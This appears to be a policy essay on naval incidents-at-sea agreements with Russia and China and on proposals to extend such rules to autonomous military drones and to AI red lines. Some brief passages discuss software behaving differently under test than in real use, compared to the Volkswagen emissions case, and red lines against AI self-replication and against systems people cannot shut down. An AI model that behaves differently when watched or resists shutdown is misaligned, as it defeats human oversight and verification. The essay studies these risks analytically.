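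Much of the friction between China and Japan is over where ships go, which rules of conduct do not restrict. SIPRI reports that a Chinese naval vessel entered Japanese territorial waters in November 2021, the first to do so since 2017. In December 2022 Chinese vessels made their longest continuous patrol around the disputed Senkaku/Diaoyu Islands since Japan's government bought them in 2012. A captain could do either while observing every signal in CUES.

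In the Philippine case, the rules don't cover all the ships involved. On 11 August 2025 a Chinese destroyer collided with a Chinese coast guard cutter while both were chasing a Philippine coast guard ship near Scarborough Shoal. CUES covered only the destroyer, so even if both navies had followed it perfectly, the two coast guard ships would have been outside its rules.

The declaration that China and the Southeast Asian states signed in 2002 covers more of the dispute between China and the Philippines, because its signatories undertook not to settle uninhabited reefs. Pedrozo (2021), in *Is a South China Sea Code of Conduct Viable?*, notes that China reclaimed over 3,200 acres in the Spratly Islands between 2013 and 2015, while the other claimants together had reclaimed 172 acres in forty years. The declaration was meant to lead to a binding code. Pedrozo mainly objects that the draft code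 does not define the area it would cover, although Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam all wanted it defined. China could therefore sign the code and then exclude the disputed waters, much as Xu did with CUES.

### Unused tools

In 2023, a newspaper editorial called for an INCSEA with China. Winkler replied that one was hardly necessary, because the existing agreements already contained the tools that had made INCSEA succeed. He then tried to explain why those tools had worked less well with China.

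One reason is the legal dispute over China's EEZ. Winkler expects the delegations to keep talking past each other until the two governments agree on what counts as international waters. The U.S. Indo-Pacific Command describes the MMCA talks as "not designed to resolve areas of disagreement".

Disputes over incidents are also more public now than during the Cold War, when the US Navy had a stamp for papers that only the Americans and Soviets were to see. Peter Schoette, an American diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s, recalled a Soviet admiral admitting that one of his pilots had broken the agreement and promising to punish him. Today a commander is more likely to learn of an accusation from social media. Winkler doubts that a Chinese admiral would ever admit to bad flying after the publicity over a fighter's close approach to an American B-52 in 2023.

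Publishing the intercept count during the American campaign of 2023 probably put some pressure on Beijing before the summit and may have contributed to the later decline, but it also made a quiet admission less likely. A navy should keep its film for the review if it believes the other side's captains are acting on their own, but it has more reason to publish if it believes they are acting on orders.

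Winkler's third explanation is that Warner and Gorshkov signed INCSEA on behalf of their governments, while the Chinese agreements are between defence ministries. China's central government has repeatedly ordered its ministry to break off military contacts, usually over Taiwan. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* describes earlier crises that damaged these contacts, including the mistaken NATO bombing of China's embassy in 1999 and the EP-3 collision. Between December 2021 and April 2024, the MMCA went more than 27 months without a session. By Winkler's account, the longest comparable delay to the INCSEA review during the Cold War was six months, from May to November 1985.

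He therefore suggests that an American president and Xi sign a proper INCSEA at a summit, which might make the meetings harder to cancel. But this is hard to reconcile with Paparo's view that the aggressive flying was ordered from above. If Xi's government wanted the intercepts, the defence ministry's lack of authority was not the problem, and Xi could ignore an agreement he had signed himself as easily as he had ignored the ministry's.

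### Russia and the original agreement

The text of the agreement with Russia stayed the same, but the politics changed. SIPRI describes how ships and aircraft met more often in European waters after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. NATO's naval groups and the US Navy sailed and exercised more in the Baltic and Black Seas, and the Russian Navy watched them closely. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Turkey closed its straits to Russian warships other than those returning to base. Russian ships bound for the eastern Mediterranean then had to sail from the Northern Fleet's bases, and NATO ships monitored them.

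In April 2014 a Russian Su-24 attack aircraft flew low over the destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Black Sea. The Russian fleet commander later said on state television that the flight was meant to show a readiness to use force. Asked about it in the same programme, President Putin called it "hooliganism" by the commanders and said nobody had told him, as Saradzhyan recounts. If that is true, the flight was the kind of unauthorised risk that INCSEA was written to reduce. But the denial was also convenient for Putin, and a commander who boasts about such a flight on state television presumably does not expect to be punished for it.

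Two years later, on 11 and 12 April 2016, Su-24s made repeated low passes near the same ship, this time in the Baltic. The US Navy said that one pass came within about 30 feet, that some were simulated attacks, and that the ship had to interrupt flights by an allied helicopter. By this account, the Russians clearly broke INCSEA's ban on simulated attacks. Russia maintained that its pilots had observed the safety rules.

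Eight weeks later the two navies held their annual review in Moscow, and the next one in Newport, Rhode Island, on 25 July 2017, according to the U.S. European Command. By then Washington and Moscow had suspended two other working groups because of Ukraine, one on arms control and one on cybersecurity. The naval reviews continued, as they had after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

The agreement did not end the close calls. In June 2019 the Russian destroyer Admiral Vinogradov and the American cruiser Chancellorsville came within 50 metres of each other in the Philippine Sea while the cruiser was recovering a helicopter. The US Navy said the destroyer had come up from behind and to the right and closed to an unsafe distance. The Russian Navy said the cruiser had abruptly changed direction and crossed the destroyer's path. Settling the dispute would require comparing both ships' tracks,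 which is the purpose of the review, but each navy had already accused the other in public.

INCSEA was still in force in December 2023, according to Winkler, nearly two years into Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine and nine months after a Russian fighter struck an American drone over the Black Sea. Saradzhyan listed the DMA Agreement as also in force in January 2020. Winkler does not mention any review since the 2022 invasion. An agreement can stay in force simply because neither government withdraws, but a review requires both sides to agree to meet.

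Moscow and Washington added new rules after 2014, even though Russia was under sanctions over Crimea. Russia began flying combat missions over Syria in 2015, a year after the United States, and the two governments signed a memorandum requiring their aircrews to keep a safe distance. They also set up a communications link on the ground in case radio contact in the air failed. In November 2017 their officers reportedly agreed to treat the Euphrates as a dividing line and to give notice before crossing it. The Americans also told the Russians where US special forces were so that Russian aircraft would not bomb them.

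### Rules and orders

Syria suggests that sceptics are right about the motive but often describe it too broadly. Two governments on very bad terms can still share an interest in avoiding a particular kind of accident. In Syria each side had pilots at immediate risk and little to gain from a collision. Off China's coast the Americans want safer flights, but Beijing may prefer them to feel dangerous, so the same memorandum would be much less useful there.

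The Chinese record also suggests that conduct depends more on whom Beijing wants to intimidate, and when, than on the written rules. The rules stayed the same from 2018 to 2024, while risky intercepts of American aircraft rose about fivefold or more and then fell. The fall came after a decision by the two presidents. Japan, which shares CUES with both countries, was still reporting dangerous flying in 2025. A stronger text would probably not have been enough either, since Russian aircraft made their passes at Donald Cook under a binding agreement that both navies had used for over forty years.

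Procedure may still play a smaller role, which these cases neither confirm nor rule out. When a government orders its crews to keep their distance, it helps if they already share signals with the other side and have agreed on what counts as too close. A review lets the other navy report crews who didn't follow the order. USS Fort Worth's encounters in 2015 went as one would hope, but quiet encounters rarely make the news and nobody has published a count of them. Without a count, there is no way to tell whether CUES made the average encounter safer while deliberate harassment grew.

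We can't conclude that INCSEA's binding status is why it works better with Russia than its imitations do with China, because the two relationships also differ in how senior the signatories were, how much the reviews stay out of the press, and whether the parties agree about the law of the sea. A change in China's legal position would be a useful test, because it would remove one of these differences without changing the texts. Pedrozo forecast such a change in 2012, but in May 2026 China was still objecting to American reconnaissance near its coast.

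## Proposals to write similar rules for uncrewed and autonomous military systems

On 14 March 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted surveillance drone, over the Black Sea. According to U.S. European Command's *US Air Force MQ-9 camera footage* (2023), the fighters dumped fuel on the drone and struck its propeller, and US forces had to bring it down in international waters. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Jet Strikes U.S. Drone Over Black Sea* (2023) calls this the first physical contact between the two countries' forces since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

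Russia denied touching the drone. It said the Reaper had crashed after "abrupt maneuvering" and had violated a temporary airspace regime declared for the war, according to JURIST's *US claims military drone downed by Russian fighter over Black Sea* (2023). Russia also complained that the drone was heading towards its borders with its transponder off, according to The Conversation. The Americans had filmed the encounter, as they had filmed the Tu-16 beside the Essex, and released the footage two days later.

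Thomas Shugart, a retired US Navy captain, writes in *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024) that the Su-27's behaviour would have violated INCSEA if the Reaper had carried a crew. The treaty's definitions support him. Article I limits "aircraft" to manned military craft and requires a warship to have a crew under naval discipline. Article IV gave the Su-27's pilot duties only towards ships and aircraft as the treaty defines them, and the Reaper was neither.

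If the aircraft had carried a crew, the United States would have had a good case, but it would have rested on the treaty's vaguest clause. The Americans would have had to argue that the pilot failed to use the "greatest caution and prudence", because the ban on dropping hazardous objects protects ships, not aircraft. The United States has made that kind of complaint before, citing INCSEA by name in a statement quoted by Seapower after a Su-27 made two close passes at a crewed EP-3.

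The 1989 DMA Agreement comes closer to covering the drone. The text published by the United Nations defines an aircraft as "any military aircraft" of either side except a spacecraft and doesn't mention a crew, and the agreement protects equipment as well as people. A "commander" is anyone with authority to command the craft, which could include a remote pilot in Nevada. But hampering the other side's aircraft breaks the agreement only inside a Special Caution Area that both sides have declared. The clause on command networks might have applied if the fuel had cut the drone's control link, though its drafters were probably thinking of jammers.

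A wider definition might not have changed much. An American official told Good Morning America that the collision itself came from "pure incompetence", which is plausible, since a fighter pilot risks his own life by touching a propeller. But Moscow gave the two pilots medals, and a government that does that is unlikely to concede at a review meeting that they broke the rules.

### An autonomous incidents agreement

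The idea of a separate agreement for such machines predates the collision. In *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) argued that confidence-building measures could reduce the risks of military AI, but that the Cold War versions would probably fail unless governments adapted them. In January 2021, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre outlined an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in *AI and International Stability*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They suggested examining the idea but did not go as far as recommending it.

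The agreement Horowitz and Scharre propose would set rules for how autonomous ships, aircraft and vehicles behave when they meet another country's forces. Governments would share information about deployments in disputed areas, and their militaries would consult about incidents, perhaps over a hotline. The proposal draws on INCSEA and on prize law, the old rules on which ships a warship or privateer could attack and how it had to treat the crew. A captain months from home had to follow rules set before he sailed, as an autonomous ship would. But prize law broke down in the First World War, because a submarine that surfaced to follow it exposed itself to attack.

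They also suggest marking autonomous systems with paint, lights, flags or radio broadcasts to show how autonomous they are. Other crews can see a gun, but they would struggle to verify these labels, because a drone can switch from remote control to software without changing its appearance, and its owner may gain from a false label. Accurate labels can also be misunderstood. CNAS (2026) notes that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews twice shot down friendly aircraft with the Patriot air-defence system, partly because they misunderstood its automation. A foreign captain reading a coloured light would know far less about the system than those crews knew about the Patriot.

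Another suggestion, from Horowitz and Scharre, is to keep autonomous systems out of some areas altogether. They acknowledge that the most dangerous areas are usually the ones where governments disagree about who may be there, and that staying out could look like giving up a claim. They expect closed areas to work best where both sides already accept that the area is disputed and have some arrangement for keeping their forces apart.

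After the Reaper was lost, Lauren Kahn took up the proposal in *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* (2023). She called for basic guidelines and a protocol for accidents involving autonomous systems, so that governments know who is responsible and have a way to back down. This resembles INCSEA's attaché channel and annual review more than its rules for captains. The opening of her article, reposted by Almendron under the same title, describes nearly half an hour of harassment and notes that Americans directed everything the Reaper did, including its crash into the sea. With a fully autonomous drone, perhaps nobody could explain at the time what it was doing.

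Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes a looser arrangement, mainly a forum where governments would share information about the AI-enabled systems they deploy. He thinks it would work best in peacetime. He writes that INCSEA itself reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly".

Shugart's list is the more practical. It starts from clauses already in force and adds measures that Horowitz and Scharre do not discuss, such as a way to announce that a craft is out of control.

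| Measure | CNAS, 2021 | Shugart, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Marking | Paint, lights, flags or broadcasts showing the level of autonomy | No separate marking scheme |
| Signals | Through markings and military contacts | Standard signals and radio procedures for uncrewed craft |
| Keeping distance | Agreed rules of behaviour, no figure | Existing collision rules, revised for uncrewed craft, no figure |
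| Areas | Notice of deployments in disputed areas; some areas closed to autonomous systems | Areas where uncrewed craft go unarmed |
| Loss of control | Hotline for questions during an incident | A way to announce that a craft is no longer under control |
| Opening fire | Declared policy of firing only if fired upon | No equivalent |
| Nuclear weapons | None on uncrewed craft | None on uncrewed craft |

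The loss-of-control signal resembles PJ3 in INCSEA's table, the signal that a ship's steering has failed. It would be most useful if sent before an accident. A government that announces a loss of control only after its drone has rammed another vessel will look as if it is making excuses, and Horowitz notes how hard it is to show that a software failure was an accident. The drawback of an early warning is that the other navy learns a valuable machine is adrift.

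### Jamming, blinding and salvage

The United States and China have three texts that could cover uncrewed craft: CUES, the 2014 memorandum on ships and the 2015 annex on aircraft. Shugart found that the memorandum and CUES both appear to exclude uncrewed warships. According to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, the memorandum defines a military vessel by reference to CUES and to Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Article 29 requires a warship to have a crew under military discipline, so an uncrewed ship may not qualify. A lawyer could argue that a crew ashore counts, but neither navy can rely on the other to agree.

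The bans on particular acts have the same gap. The memorandum bars captains from shining lights at a bridge or lasers at people, but gives no guidance about blinding an uncrewed vessel's sensors, interfering with its systems or jamming its control link. These acts affect the vessel roughly as a searchlight in the eyes affects a helmsman. Jamming may be worse, because a drone that loses its link either drifts or falls back on its own software, and the navy that jammed it may not know which. The drafters of a Chinese version could copy the DMA Agreement's clause on interference.

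The rules on salvage also leave a gap. Under the memorandum, neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels or aircraft without consent, but this protects an uncrewed vessel only if it counts as a military vessel. In December 2016, two years after the governments signed the memorandum, a Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater drone off the Philippines while the crew of the drone's mother ship was asking for it back by radio. China returned it five days later. After the Black Sea collision, the officials cited in *Russian Jet Bumps Air Force Drone over Black Sea* (2023) also had to address whether Russia might recover the wreck, which could have let it pass American technology to countries such as Iran.

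An uncrewed vessel may have no equipment for answering on the usual radio frequencies, so a captain who calls it on channel 16 may get no reply and not know whether anyone is listening.

Shugart gives the United States three options. It could declare, alone or with allies, that it will apply the existing texts to its uncrewed craft. China would not need to consent, but Shugart warns that it may distrust a rule the Americans wrote first. The United States could instead negotiate a small amendment with China that adds uncrewed craft to the current agreements, with both sides following existing international guidance until the international rules are updated. Or it could seek new agreements on nuclear weapons, exchanges of information, loss of control and areas where uncrewed craft carry no weapons.

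The small amendment looks the most realistic. Southeast Asia's defence ministers already included uncrewed aircraft in their 2018 guidelines, so the drafting is clearly possible. The amendment would also settle whether drone incidents belong on the agenda of the annual US-Chinese maritime talks, but it would do little about harassment that Beijing has ordered.

The unarmed areas are less plausible. Shugart doubts that the two governments would agree on permanent ones, so he suggests that either could declare an unarmed area when tensions rise. But he also expects such measures to be weakest in a full crisis, when commanders would have the most reason to want their drones armed.

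Shugart's doubt comes from scenario exercises. Founders Pledge, a charity that helped pay for the work, describes one held at a CNAS workshop in 2023. In the scenario, set in 2030, China was holding live-fire exercises in the Spratly Islands and the United States was sending forces to support the Philippines. Both sides had many autonomous systems in the air and at sea. Groups of officials, officers and researchers imagined how the crisis would develop depending on which measures the two countries had agreed beforehand. Shugart reports that such measures "may be ineffective during full-blown crises" but doesn't report any scores or how many games were played. Such exercises are also a poor guide to what governments would do, but the finding fits what happened on the India-China border in 2020.

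### Losing a machine instead of a crew

Shugart also argues that uncrewed systems might make a crisis safer. No crew dies when a drone is destroyed, so the government that lost it can more easily let the matter drop. A rival can therefore destroy one to show resolve without forcing a war. For the same reason, both sides may attack each other's drones more often. He calls this a "stability-instability paradox", a term from nuclear strategy for the idea that two countries deterred from a major war may feel freer to fight small ones.

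Some evidence suggests that losing an uncrewed aircraft is less likely to lead to escalation than an incident that puts people at risk. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump said he cancelled a retaliatory strike because it would have killed about 150 people, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The Reaper's loss did not lead to fighting either. In the EP-3 collision, by contrast, a pilot died and a crew was detained.

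The other half is less certain. The American official who spoke to Good Morning America said Russian fighters had sprayed fuel at crewed aircraft before, but never at a US military drone, so the Russians had not used this tactic only against drones. The contact also did not settle the dispute, as the Americans kept flying and the Russians still objected. The Moscow Times (2024) reported that in June 2024 Russia's defence ministry said American drone flights over the Black Sea had increased, promised a response and warned of a "direct confrontation" with NATO.

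Whether drones make a region safer depends on how often the two sides attack them. If losing a drone is a tenth as likely to start a war as losing a crewed aircraft, the advantage disappears once drones are lost ten times as often. Nobody has good figures for either ratio. The advantage also depends on nobody being hurt. If a drone hits a destroyer and kills sailors, their government will care very little that the drone had no crew.

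### Judgement and software

INCSEA's vaguer terms, such as "well clear" and "prudence", work because experienced officers know roughly what they mean and can be asked afterwards why they thought 200 metres was enough. For an autonomous vessel, someone has to decide months in advance what "well clear" means in fog, in a crowded strait or beside a carrier that is about to turn.

Horowitz and Scharre wrote in 2021 that an officer can follow an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", but that even the most advanced AI could not understand such broad guidance. This is out of date, since language models now routinely interpret such instructions. But a rival navy needs to know what the machine will do, and a model whose actions vary with the situation may be harder to predict than a simple program that always turns right.

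The rival also cannot read the code that steers a navy's drones. No navy will hand it over, because it would reveal what the sensors can see and how to fool them. Founders Pledge says that nobody can verify from a distance whether a person or software is in control, and gives this as a reason for the CNAS project to treat all uncrewed craft as one category. Many remotely piloted craft will probably switch to software control anyway when they lose their link.

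Horowitz and Scharre propose regulating behaviour, as INCSEA already does, because behaviour is visible even when the code is not. Shugart likewise thinks the best rules are ones each side can check for itself. He adds that China tends to see inspections as an advantage for the stronger side and wants trust to come first, so China is more likely to accept a rule that needs no inspectors.

Drones strengthen the case for the fixed distances that the US Navy refused in 1972. A rule such as "stay 500 metres away unless invited closer" is easy to program, and the other side can use radar to check whether the drone obeyed, whereas "be prudent" is difficult to program and almost impossible to check. The old objection that photography requires getting close is also weaker now that cameras are better. Yet neither Shugart nor Horowitz and Scharre propose a figure. One drawback of a fixed distance is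 that a hostile captain could herd a drone by steering towards it, knowing that it must keep away.

Outside observation can only partly show whether drones follow the rules. By the rule of thumb applied earlier to naval incidents, a hundred encounters without a violation would still be consistent with a violation rate as high as 3 per cent. A software update could also change every drone in a fleet overnight, so past behaviour is a weaker guide for drones than for human crews. And a navy could program its drones to behave differently in a crisis than in peacetime.

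A staged demonstration would also prove little. Volkswagen programmed millions of diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run cleanly only during it. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. The equivalent at sea is to collect evidence from ordinary encounters, when the other side's operators do not know which ones will be used as evidence.

The annual review could still be useful. After a complaint, the accused navy could reconstruct the track from its own logs and present it at the meeting without revealing any code. Reprimanding a captain affects only one person, whereas a navy that found a fault in its program could correct every copy at once, but every copy would have the fault until someone found it.

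The hardest rule to write is one for when a drone may shoot. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that a country could declare a "shoot-second posture", under which its armed autonomous systems fire only if fired upon. If every country did this, no drone would start a fight. They compare the declaration to announcing which side of the road you will drive on. It would suit countries that want above all to avoid an accident. But Shugart argues that in missile warfare at sea, the side that attacks effectively first usually wins, so a navy that expected war would be tempted to abandon the promise.

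The promise also depends on the machine recognising an attack correctly. Suppose a navy operates a thousand armed drones, each meets a rival craft once a day, and the software mistakes one harmless encounter in 10,000 for an attack. A drone somewhere in the fleet would then wrongly open fire about every ten days, and the other side's drones would be entitled to fire back. A fleet of that size is plausible, since the Pentagon announced an initiative called Replicator in 2023 to field several thousand autonomous systems within two years. The posture would not have helped the Reaper either, because nobody fired at it.

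### Interaction at machine speed

Two programs can also produce a bad result together even when each works as intended. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used software to price the same textbook about flies. One program set its price at 0.9983 times its competitor's, to be slightly cheaper. The other set its price at about 1.27 times the first one's. Each round of changes raised both prices by about 27 per cent, and the book eventually cost more than 23 million dollars. Neither seller would have found the problem by testing only his own program.

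Those programs changed their prices about once a day, so the mistake was slow and harmless. Two armed drones could respond to each other as many times in seconds. If each responds to an approach by moving slightly closer and aiming a sensor, an ordinary meeting could become a collision or an exchange of fire before an officer looks at the screen. A 2024 Foreign Affairs article warned that competition in autonomous weapons would probably lead to war "at machine speed and beyond human control" and argued for practical rules even if a complete ban is unrealistic.

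Stock exchanges have already had to deal with fast automated systems. On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell, partly because of automated selling, then recovered most of the loss, all within about half an hour. During the fall, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers stopped trading in the main stock-index future for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and then began to recover. American exchanges now also have circuit breakers that halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent, except near the end of the trading day, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20 per cent. The 7 per cent rule halted trading four times in March 2020.

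A naval version might require all uncrewed craft within 20 miles of a collision to move apart and hold their fire for 15 minutes, while officers use a hotline to find out what happened. Both the collision and the response would be visible on radar. The craft would need the rule in their own software, because a commander cannot recall one that has lost its communications link. Horowitz and Scharre compare this problem to the Battle of New Orleans in 1815, which the British and Americans fought after their negotiators had signed a peace treaty, because the news had not arrived.

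Every order for a share passes through an exchange's computers, so the exchange can stop all the traders at once, and none of them gains by ignoring the halt. No one has that control at sea, where two navies would each operate their own circuit breaker. A commander who paused would have to trust that the other side had paused too. If it had not, an aircraft flying at 200 metres a second could cover 180 kilometres during a 15-minute pause. A 30-second pause would reduce that distance to six kilometres, but officers could hardly investigate a collision in that time. The rule might therefore be useful in peacetime, when neither side expects an attack, but would be least reliable in the kind of crisis that Shugart's players were asked to imagine.

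### Progress by 2026

The civilian rules are changing slowly. Shugart lists the changes the COLREGs need for remotely operated and autonomous vessels, including new definitions, lights, shapes, sound signals and distress signals, and a decision about what a remote operator is responsible for. In 2025 the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, set a timetable for a separate code on autonomous merchant ships, with a voluntary version planned for May 2026 and a mandatory one that would take effect in 2032. That code is not meant for warships, but the COLREGs apply to them, so revising the COLREGs would do more for naval drones.

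Most diplomacy on military AI has produced general principles. By Horowitz's count, sixty countries have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. It includes guidelines for governments to test their systems and be able to switch off any that misbehave, but no signals or procedures for encounters with a rival's forces. China and Russia have not endorsed it.

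China has shown some interest in such rules. In 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, publicly recommended that China and the United States adopt confidence-building measures that would cover military AI, and used INCSEA as his example. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. That was easier to agree to than a rule for drones at sea, because it probably didn't require either country to change what it was doing.

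In spring 2026 Horowitz still described the autonomous incidents agreement as something governments could negotiate, and he suggested building it on the existing US-Chinese maritime talks. He says one reason for American reluctance is that explaining how to make an autonomous system safer may help China build one that works better in war. This problem had no real equivalent in 1972, because teaching the Soviets a flag signal did not make their ships fight better. Horowitz would prefer to share methods that improve safety without improving performance, but admits that nobody yet knows how to separate the two.

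## The case for prohibitions on AI instead of rules of conduct

An agreement modelled on INCSEA would set rules for how rival forces' drones behave when they meet, but leave each side free to build and send them. For at least some uses of AI, many campaigners and most governments want to go further and forbid certain weapons, capabilities or decisions outright, however carefully the machine behaves.

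### What the campaigns and governments want

Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the broadest demand, the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It defines a red line as a prohibition on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Its launch statement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), asked governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award. They want a treaty, national regulators that license advanced systems, and perhaps an inspection body like the one for nuclear energy.

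The campaign gives examples of red lines but endorses none of them, and leaves the wording to later talks between scientists and diplomats. That probably helped it collect signatures, since people can agree that red lines are needed without agreeing on what they should be, but it also postpones the hard part, which is agreeing on specific lines. On 19 November 2026, six weeks before the campaign's deadline, President Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

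The campaign against autonomous weapons is older and narrower. Unlike remotely piloted drones such as the Reaper, these weapons select and attack targets without anyone approving the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who switches one on may not know what it will hit, or when and where. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups asked for a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

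The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that already covers mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, discussed the question in Geneva that November. They decide by consensus, so one government can block a text. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel did not, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that government experts now have two years to write an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The parties agreed to "develop" the instrument because some delegations refused to "negotiate" one, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

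Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, which relays reporting from The Guardian, lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that preferred a non-binding text, and China among those open to a new protocol. China may give up little by supporting one, since Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) recorded that China wanted to ban only the use of autonomous weapons, which would leave it free to develop them.

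The closest thing to an agreed red line between rivals concerns nuclear weapons. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser called it the two countries' first such statement. Dawn reported that China's official summary contained the same affirmation.

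The Global Call cites the Lima statement as an agreed principle, but its own version also covers "critical command-and-control decisions". The Lima wording covers only the decision to use a weapon, so either country could still let software interpret radar warnings and draw up the options from which a president chooses.

Two years later the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had gone further. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says they agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then refers to "major military actions". These are very different promises, and neither makes clear whether the human has to decide or only take part. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi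 saying that AI should always remain under human control, but doesn't mention a military pledge. The declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin issued the same day, printed in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), doesn't mention AI.

### Whether everyone can see the line

Supporters of prohibitions argue that a clear line is easier to keep than a standard such as "prudence". The best-known explanation is Thomas Schelling's. His *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) describes asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if neither could contact the other beforehand. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The station had no special merit as a meeting place, but each person expected the other to think of it. Economists call such an answer a *focal point*.

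Schelling noted that two armies can recognise "no gas" as a limit without discussing it, while "some gas" leads to arguments about how much, where and when. Events on the India-China border in 2020 offer some support for this. The rule against shooting largely held, while the vaguer arrangements about patrols broke down.

A prohibition has to be simple to state, and each side has to be able to see when the other breaks it. A ban on nuclear explosions meets both conditions. A requirement that a human approve every attack meets only the first, because a missile does the same damage whether a person or an AI chose the target. Anews notes that public information does not always show how much people were involved in a particular attack.

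Even with full access to the records, it could be unclear whether a human was in control. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of that war, according to Antena 3, which also says the United States has used AI-based targeting there. One officer approving 1,000 targets in turn over 24 hours would have had less than 90 seconds for each. He would have been formally in control but could hardly have checked much.

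Most of the Global Call's examples have similar problems.

| Example of a red line | What someone would have to judge | Who could detect a breach |
|---|---|---|
| No AI authority to launch nuclear weapons | Whether a person who follows the software's advice has decided anything | Hardly anyone abroad, before a launch |
| No killing without meaningful human control | How much time and information the person needs | Investigators with access to the attacker's logs |
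| No mass manipulation by AI more persuasive than human experts | Which experts, and how to measure persuasion | Outsiders, if they can test the model |
| No self-replication or significant self-improvement without human authorisation | What is "significant", and how specific the permission must be | Mainly the developer |
| No system that people cannot shut down at once if they lose control | What counts as losing control | Inspectors who can run a test |

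Neither campaign proposes a ban on AI technologies in general, though defenders of rules of conduct sometimes say that bans on AI are hopeless. Puscas (2022), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, calls such a blanket ban "both unfeasible and unrealistic". She also writes that confidence-building measures cannot replace arms control treaties or other binding instruments.

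Prohibitions on AI are also hard to define because AI capability increases by degrees and serves many purposes. A program that finds flaws in software helps the people who repair them as well as the people who exploit them. The Global Call suggests forbidding the uncontrolled release of systems that find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can fix them. Under that rule, the same program could be legal to release one year and illegal the next if defenders became slower.

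Governments can still set a limit on something that varies by degree if they can measure it. Any speed limit is somewhat arbitrary, but drivers know what it is. SALT I, the 1972 agreement on strategic arms, limited missile launchers, which each side could count from satellites. For AI, a government might limit the computing power used to train a model. But developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, so a fixed limit would allow more capable models every year. Prohibitions on specific acts, such as launching a nuclear weapon, at least do not loosen in this way.

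### Whether rules make the activity respectable

Campaigners also fear that a code of conduct legitimises whatever it regulates. When CCW members considered voluntary measures on autonomous weapons in 2021, Human Rights Watch objected that such measures "would pave the way for" widespread development and use. An American proposal for a code of conduct received little support that year.

INCSEA gave naval surveillance a kind of approval when it set rules for trailing a carrier. That approval changed little, because surveillance was already legal and both navies intended to continue it. Implied approval is a more serious worry for a weapon that many armies have not yet adopted, because a government deciding whether to buy one may treat a code of conduct as permission.

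The record since 2021 only weakly supports the claim that voluntary rules reduce demand for a treaty. The United States launched its voluntary declaration on military AI outside the CCW in 2023, yet support for a treaty grew from 40 countries in 2021 to about 100 in 2026, although the two counts may not use the same test. Russia resisted a treaty without ever endorsing the declaration, so it didn't need a voluntary code as an excuse.

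The landmine precedent better supports the campaigners' opponents. In 1996 the CCW's members tightened their restrictions on mines without banning ordinary anti-personnel mines. Many governments thought this was too weak, and the following year they agreed to a complete ban outside the CCW. The restrictions had not made mines acceptable enough to prevent a ban. But the United States, Russia and China did not join the ban, and they might have rejected anything stronger than the restrictions.

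The campaigners accept the idea of a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates others. Such a treaty would permit armies to use the regulated weapons, so it would give some of the approval the campaigners warn against. Their real objection seems to be to codes that replace law, which is easier to defend than the claim that regulation amounts to approval.

### Accidents that allow no second attempt

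INCSEA's annual review examines incidents after they happen, which does not help if the first serious accident cannot be undone. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the organisers of the Global Call, says in HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025) that the aim is to prevent potentially irreversible risks, and "not to react after a major incident occurs". Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the international body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, signed the call for a similar reason, to prevent damage that may be irreversible.

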